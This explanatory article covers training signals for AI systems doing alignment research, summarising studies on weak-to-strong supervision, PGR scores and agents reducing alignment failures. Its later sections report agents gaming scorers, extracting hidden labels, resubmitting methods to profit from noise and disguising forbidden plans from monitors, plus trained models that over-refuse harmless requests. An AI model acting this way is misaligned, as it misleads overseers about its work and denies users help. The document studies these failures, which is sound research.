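# Training signals for AI systems that do alignment research

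## What a training signal is, and why alignment research lacks an easy one

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. Few people work on it. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 did by 2025. AI companies hope to hand a growing share of the work to AI systems. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction.

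A training signal is anything that scores or demonstrates good work, which developers can use to change a model or choose among its outputs. For a chess program, the signal can be wins and losses, and for a model that writes code, it can be whether the code passes tests. Much of alignment research has nothing comparable, so researchers have proposed substitutes, including expert ratings, verdicts from other AI models, citation counts and imitation of human researchers.

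The best-known plan to automate alignment research is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published in July 2023. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the new team, gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, using 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. Their first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". In an AXRP interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said they would train this researcher, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. The first item on the team's list was the signal that alignment research lacks, one for training AI on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate. OpenAI expected to get it from AI systems that help evaluate other AI systems.

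That team later collapsed, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic with much the same goal. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes that goal as building a model that is as good as its makers at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. Leike wrote that Anthropic had spent a good part of 2025 on tasks without clear success criteria, but had made little progress on the hard ones and did not really know why.

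### How a score changes a model

A language model writes by drawing one fragment of text after another from a set of probabilities, and those probabilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. Training means adjusting the weights. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model a task, sample several outputs, obtain a score for each, and shift the weights so that the high-scoring outputs become more likely and the low-scoring ones less so. In the simplest version, each output contributes

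change in weights = step size × (score − average score) × (direction that makes this output more likely)

Suppose the task is to plan an experiment that would reveal whether a model lies, and four sampled plans score 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, for an average of 0.5. The update makes the 0.9 plan more likely, makes the 0.2 plan less likely with a somewhat smaller push, makes the 0.4 plan slightly less likely, and leaves the 0.5 plan alone. After many such rounds, the model being trained, called the policy, produces more of whatever scored well.

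This formula doesn't include the reasons for a score, so a plan that earned 0.9 for being sound changes the weights as much as one that earned 0.9 for only sounding convincing. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages a model from pointing out flaws in its own work, because admitting a flaw lowers its score.

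Some scores come from an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer, and others come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge a sample of outputs. Developers commonly train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments, because having people judge every output would be too expensive. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) called this the main method for steering the models of the time, and said it was very effective as long as the raters could tell good behaviour from bad.

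In imitation, the developer takes a finished piece of good work, such as a research plan by an experienced scientist, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write that text. Training does not use or score the model's own attempts, so there is no score for the model to learn to game. But imitation demands more of people in one respect, because a demonstrator has to write a good plan, whereas a rater can often pick the better of two plans she could not have written herself. Burns and colleagues point out that both methods assume high-quality human supervision.

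### Training and selection

A score can also be useful when the model's weights stay fixed. In best-of-n selection, for example, a developer might ask a model for twenty research plans, score them all and keep the best, but this doesn't make the model any better at planning.

Several of the best-known results on automated alignment researchers are of this kind. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran an experiment at Anthropic in which agents submitted their results to a remote scorer as often as they liked and built on what scored well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents compete on a leaderboard and took the winning methods from it. The agents in these studies trained small models as experimental material, but their own weights did not change. They were copies of Claude, Anthropic's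 own model, and received the scores only as text to read before the next attempt.

So these experiments are evidence that an existing model can search well when it has a good score to guide the search. They don't show what would happen if the scores were used to train the researcher model. As a step toward that, Wen and colleagues suggest that later automated researchers could be trained on the agents' logs, which record every failed attempt as well as the successes.

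The distinction between selection and training matters most when the score is wrong. In selection, a faulty score spoils the choice of one output. Chen and colleagues warn of a mild case. For each problem, they reported the best of roughly 150 methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the winner is. In training, a faulty score changes the policy itself, so the error can affect later work, including work that nobody scores.

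### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How good a score can be depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on Leike's earlier range from crisp to fuzzy.

Writing the code for an experiment is a crisp task, because the criteria are clear, someone can verify success, and experts reliably agree on it. Planning the experiment is a fuzzy task, since there is no answer key and two competent researchers may rank the same two plans differently. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. People easily recognise a picture of a bus, though they cannot easily define what makes it one, and Bowkis and colleagues count ordinary writing among the fuzzy tasks for which human feedback works well.

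Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe, are hard to supervise because human judgement may be wrong in a consistent direction. Averaging ten raters' scores for an experimental plan reduces error if their mistakes are unrelated, but if they all overlook the same flaw, averaging doesn't correct for it, however many raters are added. Reinforcement learning on those scores then favours outputs that contain the flaw whenever it makes them look better. Similarly, suppose ten papers each find no sign that a model is covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If all ten depend on one untested assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings, and there is no known correct answer for how much weaker.

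There is some historical reason to take shared error seriously. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and physicists dropped the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because its hypotheses were testable. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can count on the same recovery, since an over-optimistic verdict could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. They build on this doubt in a wider argument against relying on automated alignment research.

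A single piece of work can also mix the categories. One of their examples is an agent that saves its test of whether a model is scheming in a file named scheming_test.py. The code may run perfectly and would pass a unit test, but a crisp check on the code would not detect that the model being tested can read the file name and learn what the test is for.

### Why capabilities research has a benchmark to climb

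Capabilities research, the work of making models more able, usually targets properties that are easy to measure. A team trains a model, runs it on a benchmark, changes the training procedure and runs the benchmark again. Each run produces a score, and an AI agent can use that score to guide the next change as well as a person can.

The corresponding number for alignment would be how often a deployed model does something harmful that its developers did not intend, especially when the stakes are high. Researchers cannot safely put a model they don't trust into high-stakes situations to count its failures, so they measure substitutes. A typical honesty test, for example, pressures a model to state something it knows to be false and counts the lies. The score describes the model's behaviour on those prompts. Researchers can only infer, with some uncertainty, whether the same model would be honest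 in a long task for a real client when it could gain from lying.

The inference can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested. Leike reports that Anthropic found a dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice when it was under evaluation. After the team removed the dataset, the model noticed less often and also behaved better. Leike's best guess is that this awareness explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's alignment scores during 2025. He may well be right, but this is a judgement from indirect evidence, of a kind that no benchmark provides.

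Researchers disagree about how much of alignment research lacks a score. Wen and colleagues call a problem outcome-gradable if a measured result settles whether an attempt succeeded, and write that most alignment research today is not. Leike, a coauthor of that study, gives a longer list of areas where progress has become measurable. Automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript, measures the alignment of released models, and automated attacks measure progress on keeping untrusted models under control. For several other areas, he names a metric called performance gap recovered.

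Burns and colleagues introduced that quantity for an experiment about supervision. They wanted to know whether people could supervise an AI system more capable than themselves, and they let a small model stand in for the people. First they trained the small model on correct labels and measured its accuracy, the weak performance. Next they had it label fresh examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels, which gave the weak-to-strong performance. Finally they trained the larger model on correct labels to find the best it could do, the strong ceiling. The formula, as it stands in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), is

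PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model gets 60% right, and the large one gets 75% after training on the small model's flawed labels and 80% after training on correct ones, then PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 1 means that the large model did as well with the flawed labels as with correct ones, and 0 means that it did no better than the small model. The same fraction works for any method with a baseline and a best attainable score. It is the method's gain over the baseline, divided by the gap between the baseline and the best score. Chen and colleagues use it for safety benchmarks, where a negative value means that a method made the model worse.

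When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 with supervision at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% once they added a training term that reinforced its own confident answers. The method did notably poorly at predicting which of ChatGPT's replies people would prefer, which is discouraging because a reward model for research would have to do something similar.

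The last training run needs correct labels, which Burns and colleagues acknowledge will not exist for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. They add that it may be unusually easy to draw knowledge out of today's large models, because these models were trained on a great deal of human-level work. PGR therefore measures success on simulated versions of the supervision problem, where the experimenter has the answers. Leike lists scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors, as measurable, while Chen and colleagues give it as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. They probably differ because Leike is describing the simulated problem and Chen and colleagues are describing the real one.

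Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, classes running experiments toward an already chosen metric as empirical work, and he expects the general automation of AI research to cover much of it. He classes choosing the metric and deciding what alignment should aim at as conceptual work, which lacks a verifiable sign of progress. If he is right, the shortage of training signals affects only part of alignment research, but that part includes the decisions that determine what the measured results mean.

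### Four questions to put to any signal

A training signal often rewards something other than what its name suggests. PGR rewards agreement with hidden labels, however the agent achieves it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an agent that noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and told the large model to pick that answer without consulting the weak teacher. Raising a score in a way that bypasses the intended task is called reward hacking.

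For a signal that compares pieces of research, the natural measure of accuracy is how often it ranks the better of two pieces above the worse. The kind of error matters as much as the rate, because using more raters or repeating measurements can reduce noise but not a shared bias.

Each score can also be expensive, and reinforcement learning can require thousands of them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, scoring one method meant training a model for about 30 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor and then running the benchmarks. The same team paid human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, an expert's two-hour assessment of a research plan would cost $300. A signal that is too expensive for training may still be affordable for choosing among a few finished outputs or occasionally checking a cheaper signal.

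A training signal also has to stay accurate under optimisation. A proxy reward is an easily obtained score that stands in for the judgement one wants. Early in training, the proxy and the real quality tend to rise together, because better work is the easiest way to a better score. Later the policy may find easier ways, and the proxy keeps rising while quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. Measuring a judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs gives little warning of this, since outputs that exploit the judge's weaknesses may be rare until training makes them common. Selecting the highest-scoring output from enough attempts can have the same effect. Wen and colleagues tried to stop their agents from gaming the scorer by capping submissions, and found that a cap helped only when it was as tight as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

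## Rewarding measured results on alignment problems

The most direct answer to the missing score is to work on outcome-gradable problems. A developer can give agents such a problem and some computing power, and let them keep trying until the score stops rising. Wen and colleagues argue for this approach because alignment has more promising directions than people to pursue them. If agents took over the well-specified problems, researchers would have more time for the vague and risky ones that most need human judgment.

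The work is also cheap. An agent-hour in Anthropic's experiment cost about $22, including the training runs. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for their agents' use of the model, a small fraction of a human researcher's pay. A common objection is that today's models lack research taste, the sense of which ideas will work, but Anthropic replies that agents may not need much of it if they can run enough cheap experiments to find good ideas by trial. Chen and colleagues add that problems with measurable results are comparatively safe to automate, because methods are tested on benchmarks and there is no reviewer for the agent to mislead.

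Anthropic also hopes that agents working on scored problems will find a way to supervise strong models with weak ones that works across many fields. Developers could then use that method to train models to judge fuzzier work that has no score, such as how well a model scopes a research project.

On this view, the human job becomes designing the evaluation. Wen and colleagues describe this as finding metrics, data and models on which agents can reliably improve their scores without overfitting, or learning tricks that work only on that test. This proved hard even on problems that researchers had picked because they were easy to score.

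### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues worked on a problem introduced by Burns and colleagues, that of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with about half a billion weights, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. The two models differed a lot in ability, the small one did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the model reads two chatbot replies to the same request and predicts which one people prefer. Some of the test data came from the same collections as the training data, and the rest came from two other collections. The agents never received the correct labels.

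Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own isolated computing environment, shared findings and code with the others, and had a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. After five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, their best method reached 0.97. The agents used the scores to guide their search, and Claude itself was not trained on them.

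Small changes to the set-up made a large difference. When the nine agents started without separate directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and ended with almost three times the human PGR, far short of 0.97. They also did worse when they had to follow a prescribed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing. Without that workflow, they tended to check an idea with an experiment that needed little compute before starting a full training run.

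The comparison with people is uneven, since the two authors tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The 0.97 is probably also too high, because agents could submit as often as they wanted. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers tune against. The methods' results elsewhere are better evidence.

### One discovered method, step by step

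One of the agents' methods, called EM Posterior, reached 0.78. It assumes that the weak teacher makes more mistakes on some kinds of examples than on others, and it tries to identify those kinds.

1. The program asks the untrained strong model which of the two replies is better. It might use three wordings of the question and show the replies in both orders, which gives six answers per example, each with a degree of confidence.
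2. For each example, the program records how confident the weak teacher was, which way the strong model leaned on average, how much its answers varied, and whether teacher and strong model agreed.
3. From these four quantities, the program estimates how often the teacher is right on examples of that kind. It has no correct labels to learn from, so it picks the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
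4. Bayes' rule combines the strong model's opinion with the teacher's label, weighted by the teacher's estimated reliability, to give a probability for each answer.
5. The program trains the strong model on these probabilities, uses the trained model's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and recomputes the probabilities. It goes through this cycle twice.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is close to guessing on such examples, it might pick B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The probability of A is then

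(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

and the training label leans towards A in spite of the teacher. If the teacher is reliable on such examples, picking B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% when A is, the same formula gives A a probability of only 0.21, and the label follows the teacher.

The method therefore needs a strong model whose predictions are useful before training. When the strong model assigns each reply a 50% probability, its prior adds nothing, and the result depends only on the teacher's label and that label's estimated reliability.

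### From one dataset to others

To see whether the methods depended on the chat data, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to checking mathematical solutions and checking computer code. They could retune a method's settings but not change its parts. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the untrained strong model's own answers, and that model was much weaker at judging code.

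The researchers also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and real data about which replies people found helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, as one would expect from step 4. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited these preferences badly by asking only for a one-word choice between A and B. They may be right, but they did not try a richer method. Anthropic's summary calls EM Posterior the agents' most effective method, but the fuller report gives it a PGR of 0.78, so the trial is little evidence of how the 0.97 method would do at that scale.

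Agents that optimise on a single dataset tend to find methods tailored to that dataset and the models used. Wen and colleagues recommend that future agents optimise across several datasets and that people test the results on entirely new ones. A second Anthropic study, published in August 2026, took roughly this approach.

### Ten failures and a combined score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the revised version of their August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, one at a time. For each, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared literature survey, wrote a description of its method, used the method to train a small open model, and received scores from a separate evaluator. Every attempt began in a fresh session, so an agent's only memory was a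 file of its past attempts and their scores, plus a forum it shared with the other four.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The evaluator computed the PGR on each one, with the untrained model as the baseline and a perfect score as the ceiling, then combined the n results using their geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product. Suppose a method raises three benchmark scores as follows.

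- From 0.50 to 0.95, which closes 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 of the gap.
- From 0.60 to 0.76, which closes 0.16/0.40 = 0.4.
- From 0.30 to 0.37, which closes 0.07/0.70 = 0.1.

Scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 on three benchmarks have an ordinary average of 0.47, but their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.33. Raising the first score to 1 would increase the geometric mean only to 0.34, while raising the third from 0.1 to 0.2 would increase it to 0.42. If any benchmark stays at or below its starting point, the whole score is zero. An agent therefore gains most by improving whatever its method does worst. In the sycophancy run, the best method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another but scored only 26% overall, which implies that it closed about 8% on the third.

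Chen and colleagues report these scores for the best method on each failure. As the best of many noisy scores, they are somewhat flattering.

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Model trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
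| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
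| Hallucination | Making claims that the given source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

### How much ability a method could cost

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the evaluator also tested every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts that check whether a model follows precise instructions. It disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

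This rule allows larger losses than it appears to. With 200 questions and a score around 70%, the interval extends about six points either way, so a model can lose about twelve points before the two intervals separate. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the failures. School mathematics fell by 10 points for the reward-hacking method. Any one of these drops could be noise, but noise would seldom lower all ten instruction-following scores. Chen and colleagues concede that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability stayed the same.

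The agents also knew about the limit and planned around it. One added an entry to the shared survey that recommended a technique as an easy way to "buy back capability margin". An agent that maximizes one metric subject to a limit on another is likely to use most of what the limit allows.

The revised paper's claims are more careful than those of the original, whose title said that automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The new title drops that word and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. The abstract now describes the methods as "largely" preserving capability and calls the human researchers' methods one-shot. The original introduction said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked, while the revision refers to pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations. This correction is fair because a language model grades the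 free-form answers in some of the benchmarks. The main results did not change.

### Tests that the agents did not optimise

For each failure, the researchers withheld from the agents one benchmark that measured the same misbehaviour in a different setting. The agents working on deception, for example, tried to improve scores on a benchmark of lies under pressure, and the hidden test used a new set of incentives to deceive. In a few cases the hidden test was a different part of a benchmark the agents were already using, which is a weaker check. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

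A more demanding test used Petri, an open-source tool for automated auditing, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. Claude invented a scenario for each conversation of one, three or five turns and rated the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. Petri was the only test in the main study that the researchers had not used to select methods, because they had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading ones.

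For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 for bad behaviour, a method near the bottom scored 8.1, one in the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5, and the winner 2.1. The middle methods therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement, and the winners added little or nothing. This could be an early sign of over-optimisation, or such small models may have little room left to improve after 30 minutes of training. Four methods on each of two failures are too few to tell.

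Evaluating on several benchmarks mattered because gains on one did not reliably carry over to others. When a team of agents optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but 2% and minus 12% on two others. The researchers also set three teams to work on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, and the winning methods showed no average improvement on the tests their teams had not optimized for. On two of the three benchmarks, the most effective way to raise the score was to refuse more requests of every kind. A separate check on harmless requests caught this. On one benchmark, the methods that failed the check closed 80% of the gap on average, compared with 29% for those that passed. One of the rejected models answered only 6% of harmless requests.

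The same pressure appeared in two longer runs on larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, in which twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. The average Petri score for bad behaviour fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 on Qwen2.5-72B. But on GLM-4-32B, the best permitted method had a combined score of 21.6, while the best rejected one had 48.0, and every submission between them failed the check on refusing harmless requests. The winning method on Qwen2.5-72B passed that check by only 0.001 on a ten-point scale. With a lenient limit, the runs would have selected a model that refused too much, and the safety score would not have shown it.

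### Agents against 28 researchers

For a comparison with humans, the company Surge AI recruited 28 people who had at least a year of technical work on AI safety and a paper on one of the ten failures. They wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. Anthropic's team implemented the proposals and scored them on the same benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea.

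The researchers could not test or revise their proposals, though, and the scoring rule makes it hard for a first attempt to score well. A proposal that left one benchmark unimproved scored zero, however much it improved the others. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An agent whose first method failed in this way could read the score and try again, and a team had about 150 tries. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

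The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which results are compared. For deception, Anthropic compared averages: the agents closed 85% of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both methods trained the model to answer under pressure as it would answer the plain question, using its own honest answers as examples. The agents' version added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, which kept the model from learning to contradict whatever it read. This one case suggests that the agents' advantage came more from repeated testing than from a better starting idea.

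The researchers also ran 30 searches that began from a human proposal and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues take this as a hint that current agents may not need guidance from experienced people. But all 60 searches drew on the same survey of human research, and the agents mostly kept to well-known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier published work. The experiment therefore tests whether a human needs to pick the starting point, but not how much the agents depend on human ideas in general.

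### A weaker model training a stronger one

In the main experiments, a powerful model improved much weaker ones, but developers who hope to automate alignment expect to need today's model to align its more capable successor. In an early trial of this, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an intermediate version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The two models differed little in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, and it had to reduce all ten failures together without significantly worsening any of them.

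The AI system tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. Training on the best one, about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public data, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

That is a striking result for so little data, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 65% is the agent's best score from a search for high scores on this particular audit. Anthropic's production training presumably had many other aims, so the 72% does not measure everything it achieved. Anthropic describes the winning data as about 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that comparison is based on the number of examples and assumes that both procedures were doing the same job. The researchers caution that the finding does not directly apply to alignment overall. They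 also did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model at this stage would normally go through.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that works on a narrower problem. The agent starts from one example of unsafe behaviour, generates variations on it along with harmless counterparts, and adjusts the training mix over many rounds. The target was a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on capability tests, with as few needless refusals as possible. On a Qwen model with about seven billion weights, the agent cut sycophantic answers on an outside benchmark from 68% to 42%. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test went from 52.9% to 52.4%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so the test could not reliably detect a 1% loss. A Llama model lost ability so easily that the agent devoted 85% of the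 training mix to ordinary data, and sycophancy fell by little more than two points. Here too, the scores only guided the agent's search.

### Raising the score without doing the task

In the weak-to-strong study, agents found several ways to avoid solving the problem they had been set. Some used accidental patterns in the data. For example, solutions to the coding problems came from several language models, and an agent worked out which groups of solutions tended to be right without judging the code. Some trained the same method many times with different random starting values, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Others extracted information about the hidden labels from the scoring service.

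Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these shortcuts, and when they blocked one, the agents found another. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and used the chat data for the main search because it was the hardest to exploit. Testing on somewhat different data did not reliably expose the shortcuts, because in mathematics and code the harder test problems contained the same accidental patterns. They therefore advise testing every method on completely new datasets.

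The August study's design closed some of these routes. Each agent submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so it could not adjust individual answers to see how the score moved. The operating system blocked its access to the hidden benchmark. Before any training run, one monitor checked the agent's code for forbidden data, and another compared the code with the agent's written description, which the agent could not change afterwards. After the run, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the full record, including the agent's reasoning, for signs of cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged.

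This found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), some of which cheated in more than one way. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score from noise. In ten it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, and none became a reported result.

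The 2.4% includes only what the monitors caught. Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cases, so any blind spot in that model would affect both. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

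The rate also describes agents whose scores affected only their place on a leaderboard. If a developer used the same scores to train the agents, each successful cheat would make cheating more likely on the next problem. None of these studies measured how fast cheating would increase, or whether the monitors would continue to catch it.

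## Training on the parts of machine-learning research that can be checked

The agents in Anthropic's studies worked on alignment problems, but their scores were not used to update their weights. A developer could instead train an agent on ordinary machine-learning research, where programs can check far more of the work, and then move the trained agent to alignment. The two fields share many daily tasks. Experiments on deception and on arithmetic both need clean data, working training code, debugging when a run crashes, and a decision about which idea to test next. Most of these are crisp tasks in the sense of Bowkis and colleagues. It is a separate question whether practising them also makes an agent better at fuzzy tasks.

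A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check computes. Part of the case for training on such rewards is that written records leave out most of the research process. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, point out that finished papers and code repositories omit failed experiments and debugging, so a model trained on them gets the results but not the steps that led to them. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, add that most systems for generating research ideas use language models to rate the ideas for novelty or excitement, though a novel and well-argued idea can still fail when someone tries it.

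Four parts of machine-learning research can be checked automatically: raising a score on a modelling task, reproducing a published result, improving a small model on a fixed budget, and predicting an experiment's outcome.

### Raising a score on a modelling task

Most tasks of this kind come from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The agent receives a dataset and a goal, such as predicting taxi fares in New York, and writes code that trains a model. It then submits predictions for examples whose answers it has not seen. A program measures the error and compares it with the scores of the people who entered the original competition. MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions, uses this comparison to award bronze, silver and gold medals. It was built to test finished agents, whereas *MLE-Dojo* (2025) turns more than 200 Kaggle challenges into an environment for both training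 and testing.

Training is hard because every attempt is slow. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 196 seconds per code run on 60 MLE-bench tasks. An agent may run code many times in one attempt, and reinforcement learning needs several attempts at each of hundreds of tasks. To shorten the runs, the team, at Meta, used language models to create 848 new tasks modeled on the 60, with only 50 to 200 examples each. In one, the agent grades road damage from images, and a hidden rule sets the right grade from the share of pixels that lie on an edge. Code for the new tasks took an average of 14 seconds to run.

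The reward for an attempt adds up to at most 1.

- Up to 0.1 for writing out the reasoning in the required format.
- 0.3 for producing a valid file of predictions.
- 0.1 for passing the median threshold, a further 0.2 each for bronze and silver, and 0.1 more for gold.

A valid but poor submission earns 0.4, and one at bronze level earns 0.7. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), adds one step to simple reinforcement learning. It divides the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts at a task earn 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the last counts as +1.63 and the first two as −0.82 each.

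Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models and tested them on 22 MLE-bench competitions outside the training set. For comparison, they trained copies of these models to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at the 60 original tasks. Each model won medals in the following number of competitions.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 3 | 5 |
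| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The paper reports an advantage over imitation of 20% to 67%, which is correct but amounts to one or two competitions. The software around the model also matters. In a different agent framework, called AIDE, the trained version of the 30-billion-weight model won no more medals than the untrained one. On 62 further Kaggle tasks, a score that ranks agents against human competitors rose with training in all four combinations of model and framework. The largest gain was from 29.1 to 38.6 and the smallest from 37.7 to 37.9. The training probably helped, but it's unclear from these tests by how much.

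An earlier experiment, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), trained a model with three billion weights separately on each of 12 MLE-bench tasks, for one to three days per task. The trained copies beat much larger models that lacked this training on eight of the tasks. But the researchers scored each copy on the same task it had trained on, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can search for a good solution to one problem, and is only weak evidence about whether the model became a better engineer.

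Cai and colleagues used scores in a third way, to filter demonstrations. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 research topics and wrote starting solutions and scoring scripts for them, and 555 topics yielded a working environment. GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times. The team kept about 17,000 of the better runs and trained Qwen3 models to imitate them. On MLAgentBench, a separate benchmark, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.13 to 0.42. The eight-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.04 to 0.22, though its results varied by about 0.21 between repeated evaluations.

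In all of these tasks, someone else has chosen the question, the data and the metric. An agent gets no extra reward for noticing that the metric is a poor measure of what the user needs, or for working out why its best model outperformed the others. Datasets of about 130 examples also reward quick tinkering more than the planning that a week-long run requires.

### Reproducing a published result

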